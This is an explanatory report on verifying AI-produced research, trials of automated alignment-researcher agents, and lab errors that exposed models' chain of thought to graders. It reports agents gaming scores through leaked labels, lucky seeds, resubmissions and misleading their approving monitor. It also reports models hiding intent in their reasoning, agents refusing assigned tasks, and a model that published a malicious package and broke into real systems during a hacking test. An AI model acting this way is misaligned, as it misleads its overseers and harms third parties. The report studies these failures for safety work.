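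Two reviewers can make a similar estimate without planting errors. If one finds 50 errors, the other finds 40, and 25 are on both lists, the second reviewer caught half of the errors the first found. If the second reviewer also caught half of all the errors, there are 80 in total. But two language models may find the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones. Their lists would then overlap heavily, and the estimate would be too low.

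Planted errors are more useful for exposing bad reviewers than for proving that a paper is sound. Reviewers who miss half of the easy errors will probably miss many of the hard ones. Researchers can make the test harder by planting mistakes from real projects, as Yamamoto did with three errors from AI-drafted code.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof is a much stricter check, but it works only for claims that people can state in precise mathematical terms. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the previous ones. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a language model can therefore safely write nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. The checker is small and verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get through.

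In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this method to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that the programs would not crash on any input up to 64 MB.

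Fuzz tests could never show this by trying every input, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes. The work also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. The proofs were about 180 million lines long, but nobody needs to read them because the checker has verified them.

People do need to read the statements being proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover only 239 test entry points, not everything the libraries can do. They also assume a simplified model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and a real computer might behave differently. Most importantly, a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A program that always returned zero would pass unless the test also checked the answer.

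Writing the right statement to prove can be harder than it looks. Suppose somebody wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, and their statement requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the statement must also say that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that such statements have become the main bottleneck now that AI can write proofs easily. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the sorting example shows that the problem is real. They also point out that a proof about a mathematical model of a program applies to the program only if the model is accurate. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026)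 is optimistic about the method but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

When AI proves a famous theorem, researchers can compare the statement it proved with an accepted version. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a team of AI agents had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof, and a second program confirmed that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. This showed that the agents had not proved an easier theorem under the same name. The proof also used only Lean's three standard axioms, so the agents could not have added the theorem itself as an assumption.

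A new research claim usually has no accepted formal version, so a person has to judge whether a formal statement expresses it correctly. Conclusions from experiments also depend on data. A formal proof could show that a program calculates a one-tailed p-value correctly, but not that a one-tailed test was appropriate or that the measurements were accurate.

### Human reviewers and rising submissions

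Few studies have measured how often people catch errors in AI-written research, and their results are discouraging. In the experiment by Queen and colleagues, four people with the paper and code found only one planted error in an hour. Zhao and colleagues compared preprints with published papers and found that peer review let most invented references through. They also found that invented references disproportionately credit already prominent scholars, which may make the references look more credible.

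Reviewers also have more papers to read. The public list of 2027 submissions to STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, contains 1,665 papers, up from about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. If three members of the 99-person programme committee read each paper, each member would have about 50 papers, compared with 24 for 800 submissions. Submissions to the AI conference ICLR grew even faster, from 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027.

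STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the problem to AI tools that let people write papers on important questions without understanding them. For 2027, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, partly so that authors will be willing to stand behind their work. The committee describes these rules as experiments. Submissions doubled despite the limit, though there might have been even more without it.

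Authors must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, but they don't have to watch it. The talk tests whether authors understand their work, not whether the work is correct. An author who can explain every step is more likely to have noticed a gap in the proof. But understanding doesn't prevent every error, since Andrew Gelman presumably understood the election paper that had the wrong sign.

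Authors and reviewers may both use language models, and making submissions public allows reviewers to do so without breaching confidentiality. STOC's call for papers requires authors to disclose substantial use. The year before, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a Gemini-based tool before they submitted. Such tools can remove many mistakes early, but a similar model used later by a reviewer will probably miss many of the errors that the author's model missed.

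## Handing alignment research to AI: the plan from 2022 and the trials of 2026

Alignment research has too few people to do the work and too few to check it. In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed easing the shortage by building one AI system capable and safe enough to help align more powerful systems, which could then help align their successors. The first system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. It would not need to be perfectly aligned either, because it could do useful work without open internet access, even if only some of its ideas were good.

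The proposal assumes that good ideas are easier to recognise than to produce. Leike found this true of alignment research and wondered what the best of a million AI-generated ideas might look like. Someone would have to find it, and even a judge who is rarely fooled will accept many bad ideas from a list that long. Leike agreed that the plan would fail if people could not evaluate alignment proposals even with AI assistance, but argued that in that case they could not recognise good human proposals either. This is true, but AI can produce bad proposals much faster than people can.

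Leike also warned that a system that speeds up alignment research will probably speed up other AI research too, perhaps by more, because the daily work is similar. He expected AI research to become automated anyway, in which case the plan would not change the overall pace much.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast computing power to scale up the work, with the aim of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. AI systems would help people judge work too hard for them to evaluate alone, and automated searches would look for bad behaviour. The team would also train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests caught them,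 much as researchers plant errors in a paper to test its reviewers. OpenAI aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that executives repeatedly refused its requests for more. One source said nobody had specified how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, defended the company's approach and put more emphasis on testing the models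 it was developing.

The programme ended before it could show whether the plan would work, but in December 2023 it published research in which a weak AI model supervised a stronger one. Leike returned to this problem at Anthropic, where it became the subject of the first of the two trials below.

### When could developers hand over the work?

*Training AI to do alignment research* (Clymer, 2025) describes automating safety research as the main plan of many AI companies. Clymer has also tried to specify when companies could stop closely supervising the AI agents that do this research. Clymer argues that a company should hand over a task only if the agents are more trustworthy than the staff they would replace and more capable at everything the task requires. Clymer uses "trustworthy" to mean that the agents will keep behaving as safely as they did in tests.

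Developers could test capability by removing several years of alignment research from a model's training data and seeing whether the model rediscovers the results. Trust is harder to establish, because a model hiding its aims would behave well in tests. Clymer suggests that agents could watch one another for signs of misalignment, but this would work poorly if their misalignment were as correlated as their factual errors.

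A common objection to the plan is that people who cannot do the research themselves will reward work that merely looks convincing. Clymer replies that developers can train agents on questions about which the graders have no strong opinions, and reward them for how well they handle evidence. Clymer concedes that this would not work on a model already deceiving its developers.

Companies need not hand over everything at once. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers trusting AI fully with some tasks while keeping others under control, and expects such partial deference to matter well before full deference. Companies' public statements have also become more modest. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as a way for safety research to "keep pace" as AI begins to build itself, a looser goal than solving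 the problem by a fixed date.

### Can a weak model teach a strong one?

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, reported a trial of automated alignment researchers (AARs) in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. AARs are AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments. The team hoped that such agents could take over well-defined problems and leave people free to work on vaguer ones.

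The agents worked on a small-scale version of supervising an AI that is smarter than its supervisor. A weak model, the teacher, labels a set of examples and gets many of them wrong. A stronger model, the student, then trains on these labels. It may copy the teacher's mistakes, or it may use what it already knows to see past them. Researchers measure its success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which is the student's gain over its teacher divided by the largest possible gain:

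PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. With a teacher at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that matches its teacher gets a PGR of 0, and one that does worse gets a negative PGR.

In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The student had about eight times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the teacher. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. With the teacher and ceiling in the example above, these scores would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

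Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents shared findings and code, and sent their predictions to a separate server that returned a PGR. They could not see the correct labels.

One of their methods, which scored 0.78, treats the teacher as an unreliable witness. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, then combines the teacher's label with the student's own guess. Suppose the student thinks there is a 70% chance that answer A is better. The teacher, which is right 60% of the time on such examples, chooses B. The probability that A is better is then

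(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

The method therefore still favours A, but less confidently. The student trains on these corrected labels, which improves its guesses, and the process repeats.

The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 does not measure how much better the agents are as researchers. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and worked for a combined 800 hours. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were choosing methods by their test scores. Luo and colleagues found the same post-hoc selection in earlier research agents. This selection makes 0.97 an overestimate by an unknown amount, so results on new data are better evidence.

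### Results on new data and a production model

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on two new tasks, checking mathematical answers and checking computer code. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best idea reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It depended heavily on the student's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

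The researchers also tested one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train Anthropic's commercial models. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the full report, this idea was the unreliable-witness method, which had scored 0.78, so the idea that scored 0.97 apparently never had a production test. Anthropic nonetheless calls the tested idea the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the winning method failed in production.

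The researchers' setup may also have caused the failure. They obtained Sonnet 4's own guesses by making it choose between A and B in a single word, and these guesses were too weak to correct many labels. Letting the model reason first might have worked better. Because the researchers tested only one idea in one way, the result is limited evidence that the agents' methods fail on large models. It is still a reason to doubt that a near-perfect score on two small models will carry over to a company's real training.

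### Agents that settle on the same idea

Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without assigned directions. These agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They made much less progress than the first team, though Anthropic reports that they reached almost three times the human score. Asking Claude for a large pool of specific ideas in advance did not help either, because the pool was also full of self-training.

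To measure this narrowing, the researchers sorted the ideas into eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy, which is highest when the families are equally common:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of ideas in each family. If all nine agents work on one family, H is 0. If three agents work on each of three families, H is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. In general, H bits is as much variety as 2ᴴ equally common families.

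A later trial by Chen and colleagues, described below, found that different starting points may not keep agents' methods varied for long. Some teams of five agents received five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Other teams shared one idea. The teams with five ideas began with more variety, at 1.9 bits against 1.5, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to only 1.3 families. The extra ideas did not improve the teams' results either.

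The two trials therefore gave conflicting results on whether assigned directions help. The April trial compared one team with one other, while the jailbreak experiment ran seven teams of each kind, so its result is less likely to be due to chance. But the trials used different problems, and variety may matter more when the obvious approach is a poor one. A narrower range of approaches probably also makes the agents' errors more correlated.

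### Reward hacking that nobody predicted

The April agents also found ways to raise their scores without improving how a student learns from a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues describe several kinds:

- **Shortcuts in the data.** The most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher.
- **Lucky random seeds.** Agents repeated training with different seeds, kept the luckiest model and built on it.
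- **Leaked answers.** Agents worked out some of the hidden test labels from the scores that the server returned.
- **Running the code.** Instead of having the student judge whether a program was correct, agents ran it and looked at the result.

None of the authors had predicted any of these loopholes. They had tried hard to remove exploitable patterns from the data, but when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, around ten for hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

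Anthropic states that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. They also based the main result on the chat task, which was harder to exploit. But they recognised the shortcuts only after seeing them, so they cannot know how many they missed. Some shortcuts also worked on the harder mathematics and coding questions that the researchers set aside to test whether methods generalised. A method can therefore pass a test on harder questions of the same kind and still be useless for supervising a smarter model. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

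### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more practical job. They had to train small language models to stop behaving badly in ten ways:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick |
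| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
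| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper explaining it and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. Agents had to write the paper first, so they could not invent a justification after seeing the result.

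The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these n values, which is the nth root of their product. Closing 50%, 40% and 30% of three gaps gives a score of 39%, but closing 60%, 60% and 0% gives zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another.

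The agents had the names of these benchmarks but not the test questions. Another benchmark for each failure was completely hidden from them, in files that only the scoring program could open. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

An experiment on jailbreaks shows why it was important to use several benchmarks. Three teams of agents each tried to improve results on only one benchmark. All three did well on it, and their winning methods would have looked successful without further tests, but those methods brought almost no average improvement on the other benchmarks.

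### How much safer were the models?

The researchers also used Petri, an auditing program in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. A judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Models trained with the selected methods scored better than the untrained model for almost every type of failure and conversation length. Nobody had used the audits to choose these methods, so this is good evidence that the agents' methods changed the model's behaviour outside the benchmarks too.

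Some of the gains were much smaller in the audits than on the benchmarks. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks, but in the audits it lowered the deception rating only from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the rankings did just as well. For prompt injection, the best method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, but a mid-ranked method achieved nearly all of that reduction. Chen and colleagues examined only four methods for each failure, so they leave open whether safety really stops improving at high benchmark scores.

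The training probably also made the models worse at following instructions, and the checks mostly failed to catch this. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The score for following instructions fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single fall was statistically significant, because the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if the methods had no effect on this ability, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. That calculation treats the ten results as independent, which is not quite right because several used the same small model. The researchers acknowledge that the check can only rule out a collapse in the ability.

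A longer experiment shows what might happen without such checks. Twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters to improve on ten safety measures at once. One version scored 48.0 but had begun to refuse harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and set a limit on such refusals, so they rejected that version. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had broken the limit on refusals. If the researchers had not measured refusals, the agents' progress would have looked more than twice as great.

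In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% for alignment in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The training used only about 2,400 examples. This result is more encouraging than the production test in April, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit, so the score probably overstates how well the training worked. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures.

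### A comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety to propose methods. Each had previously written a paper on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven failures, which Chen's team implemented and scored the same way as the agents' methods. For each of the seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human idea.

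For deception, the two winning ideas were similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave to a plain question. The agents' version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

Chen and colleagues concede two biases in this comparison. One is that the agents' result is inflated because it is the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of about three points, the best would appear about eight points better than it was. The human results have the same bias, but it is much smaller because there were only about four ideas per failure.

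The other bias is that the people could not revise their ideas. An agent saw its score after every attempt and could fix what went wrong, whereas a person submitted a written plan and never saw it run. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. A small correction might have rescued some of these ideas, since an idea scores zero if it fails to improve on even one benchmark. The agents took several hours to overtake the best human ideas, so their early attempts were apparently no better.

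The trial therefore shows that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person, but not that they have better ideas than people who can also run experiments. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as those that chose their own. This suggests the agents did not need that help, at least when they could read the published research.

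### Cheating in 2.4% of attempts

After the agents finished, AI monitors read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. They found cheating in 39 (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded from the results. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts used training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported method.

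The true rate may be higher. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents and also made the final decision on each suspicious record, so it may have accepted some of the same bad excuses. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder might leave less evidence in its reasoning.

The 2.4% also excludes scores inflated by luck. An agent that reports the best result from 50 slightly different methods breaks no rule, but its score is still inflated, so the hidden benchmarks and audits were needed even when agents followed the rules.

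### Progress on tasks with a score

Together, the trials are good evidence that agents can already do useful alignment research when people give them a reliable score to improve. The agents work quickly and cheaply, and some of their methods succeed on unseen tests. The trials also show that a score becomes less reliable once agents optimise it. By measuring something other than the score, researchers discovered the unexpected tricks, the side effects and the methods that worked on only one benchmark.

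In both trials, people still had to decide what to measure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand to confirm that it tested the intended behaviour. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. The conceptual work includes designing benchmarks, which Cotton-Barratt says is often the hardest part of empirical research. Wen and colleagues expect deciding what to measure to become the main bottleneck as agents take over the experiments.

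Agents also need a benchmark to improve on, and a new or rare failure may not have one. Other failures may appear only after a model has been working for days. The agents in August could try about 150 methods because each took only half an hour to train. If every test took three days, five agents working in parallel would need three months to try that many.

Chen and colleagues titled their original blog post *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's narrower title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the evidence more fairly. The trials do not show how agents would perform on alignment questions without a trustworthy score, where critics of the plan expect the most dangerous errors to go unnoticed.

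## Errors found in AI companies' own training and testing

The monitors in the August trial found cheating partly by reading what the agents wrote as they worked. AI companies use the same kind of evidence to judge whether their commercial models are safe. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered errors in their ordinary training and testing that had put this evidence in doubt. The errors did not come from research by AI agents, and some went unnoticed through several model releases.

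### Why developers avoid grading a model's reasoning

A model's *chain of thought* is the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. It often includes the model's plans, even plans to cheat. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers used a second language model to read these chains of thought, and it caught models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems.

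Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. The reward function may be a short program that runs tests, or another language model that grades the work.

Suppose a model writes "I'll edit the test so that it passes" and then does so. If the reward function penalises that sentence, the model can avoid the penalty by not editing tests or by editing them without saying so. As long as cheating is still rewarded, hiding it earns the model more reward than stopping. OpenAI found that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made models hide their intent.

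Developers therefore try to score only the model's actions and answers, leaving its reasoning ungraded for the same reason that they keep a test set out of training. But the record of an episode contains both reasoning and actions, so developers have to keep the reasoning from reaching the reward function. If they forget, training continues and the scores look normal, so the fault can last, as the bug in a brain-imaging package did for 15 years.

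### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had passed chains of thought to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error occurred in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

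Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model does an ordinary task while secretly carrying out another. Earlier models almost never escaped detection when they wrote long chains of thought, but Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. This rise is only weak evidence that the error did harm, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, and Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error but did not show the same rise.

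In another, more reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so the exact wording did not contain useful hidden information. But the test would not detect a model that had learned to leave out certain parts of its reasoning.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes two earlier exposures of models' chains of thought (CoT). A separate technical error affected less than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The older Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the Opus 4.6 error. It also notes that Anthropic's case for the safety of Mythos Preview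 did not depend much on chains of thought, so the company may have taken less care with them than with other evidence.

Later models had the problem too. Webull reports that Anthropic put the exposure at at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that new controls are meant to bring it below 0.1%. These figures come from a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, which disclosed other silent failures. In one, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. In another, a bug in the training data taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours it was only supposed to learn to flag, which Anthropic caught during training.

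The same report revealed that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were off for contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the report. The lack of alarms could not have alerted anyone to the fault, because a working filter also raises none when nobody asks for anything dangerous.

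### OpenAI's discovery and its evidence

When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of grading. OpenAI then built a system to detect automatically when graders received a model's chain of thought, ran it on past training, and found that this had happened with several released models. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of the discovery and reports that, by OpenAI's figure, 1.5% of episodes were affected for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

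OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm. It compared scores from graders that received the reasoning with scores from graders that did not. They agreed about as often as scores from two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different wording in their instructions. If the reasoning barely affected the scores, the model had little incentive to change its reasoning.

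OpenAI also looked for changes in the models themselves, using a score introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues. The score measures how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. It stayed fairly constant through the affected parts of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on the score there either. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

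OpenAI also ran experiments to see how much grading it takes before a model starts to obscure its reasoning. All but one had more affected episodes than any released model, but the grading did not change the features of the reasoning that OpenAI measured.

### What OpenAI's tests could have missed

Redwood largely agreed. Its reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have raised about releasing these models. The remaining concern is about effects too small or rare for the tests to detect.

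The comparison of graders could miss a small effect. Suppose that two graders without the reasoning disagree on 3% of episodes just because of the wording of their instructions. If the reasoning changed another 1% of scores, the comparison would probably not show it. Yet 1% could be a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the whole process may have involved ten trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The reasoning would then have influenced the reward for

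10,000,000,000,000 × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

Redwood thinks OpenAI could have done more of this training than almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitoring. OpenAI has not disclosed the scale, so outsiders cannot check.

The monitorability score could miss a change that affects only one rare kind of thought. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in one out of every 1,000 affected episodes. The grader lowers the reward in those episodes and ignores the reasoning in all the others. The model gradually stops mentioning the desire but otherwise reasons as before, so its score stays the same. The grader would have reacted in only 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all episodes, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times as high, which is an arithmetic slip, but the scenario does not depend on it.)

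Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the exposure suppressed thoughts of this kind. OpenAI staff also thought the scenario unlikely, but could not share their reasons. Even if it happened, the model's chain of thought would probably still reveal a harmful action as the model planned it, but developers would have lost an early warning that the model had a goal it should not have. Later models might also learn to omit such thoughts, because companies train them partly on the output of earlier models.

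OpenAI's experiments on deliberate grading leave the question open because they measured other features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and some features may change much faster than others. Redwood suggests repeating the experiments with a model that occasionally mentions a bad motive, which would test the scenario directly.

Much of this evidence depends on trusting the company. OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information to its post, but Redwood writes that the revised post would not convince a reader who suspected selective reporting. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found a similar problem across the industry. They proposed five indicators that developers should publish, including how often harmful behaviour escapes a monitor and how much access to the reasoning helps to catch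 it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published only some of these, and most of the results came from private tests that outsiders could not easily repeat.

Redwood thinks that training on older models' output could threaten monitoring more than accidental grading does. So could grading the final answer, since a model that learns to make its answers look good may start to write its reasoning the same way. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists further causes, including designs that let a model reason without writing anything down. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting "a substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought could be monitored. Davies and Bearman note press reports, which OpenAI has not fully confirmed, that the model's design lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

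### How many episodes would someone have to check?

Redwood suggests that Anthropic could have found its larger error by taking 100 random episodes and inspecting exactly what the reward function received. If an error affects a share p of episodes, the probability that a random sample of n includes at least one affected episode is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error affects 8% of episodes, a random sample of 100 episodes has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one affected episode. The chance falls to about 1% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) if the error affects 0.01% of episodes.

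| Share of episodes affected | Chance that a sample of 100 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 2.7% (Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at least) | 94% | 110 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% (Anthropic's new limit) | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

Finding nothing wrong in 100 episodes is good evidence only against errors that affect more than about 3% of episodes. The inspector must also know that the reasoning should not be there, and Redwood suspects that poor communication about this may have contributed to Anthropic's errors. Redwood guesses that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and that a couple of weeks could have produced a fairly reliable check for later models.

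Inspectors are more likely to find an error if they choose where to look. Anthropic's larger error occurred in only three kinds of task, so inspectors would probably have found it by reading a few episodes of every kind, but not by reading only ordinary coding episodes, however many they read. The smaller error was concentrated near the end of training. If it affected 0.01% of all episodes, and all of those were in the last 1% of training, then 1% of the episodes in that last part would be affected. A random sample of 100 episodes from that part would have a 63% chance of including an affected one, compared with 1% for a sample of the same size from all of training.

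Redwood also proposes a test that needs no human reader. A program takes a finished episode, changes the model's reasoning but not its actions or answer, and runs the reward function again. A grader that is a language model may give slightly different scores to identical work, so the program first measures this variation. If changing the reasoning moves the reward by more than that, the reasoning must be influencing the reward. The program could test tens of thousands of episodes, enough to find the rarer errors.

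The result depends on what the program writes in place of the original reasoning. Some replacements should mention cheating or power, because a harmless paraphrase would not reveal a grader that reacts only to those topics. If the reward does not change, the grader may still have received the reasoning without using it, and only inspecting the grader's input can rule that out.

### A hacking test with a false premise

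Anthropic made a different kind of mistake when testing its models' hacking skills. In these tests, a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but some machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests.

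Neither company knew until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic then began to review 141,006 test runs, and within a day found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The evidence had been in its records since April. The search also missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for the evaluation group METR. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi cites this delay as a reason to doubt Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models were widely misbehaving.

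In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

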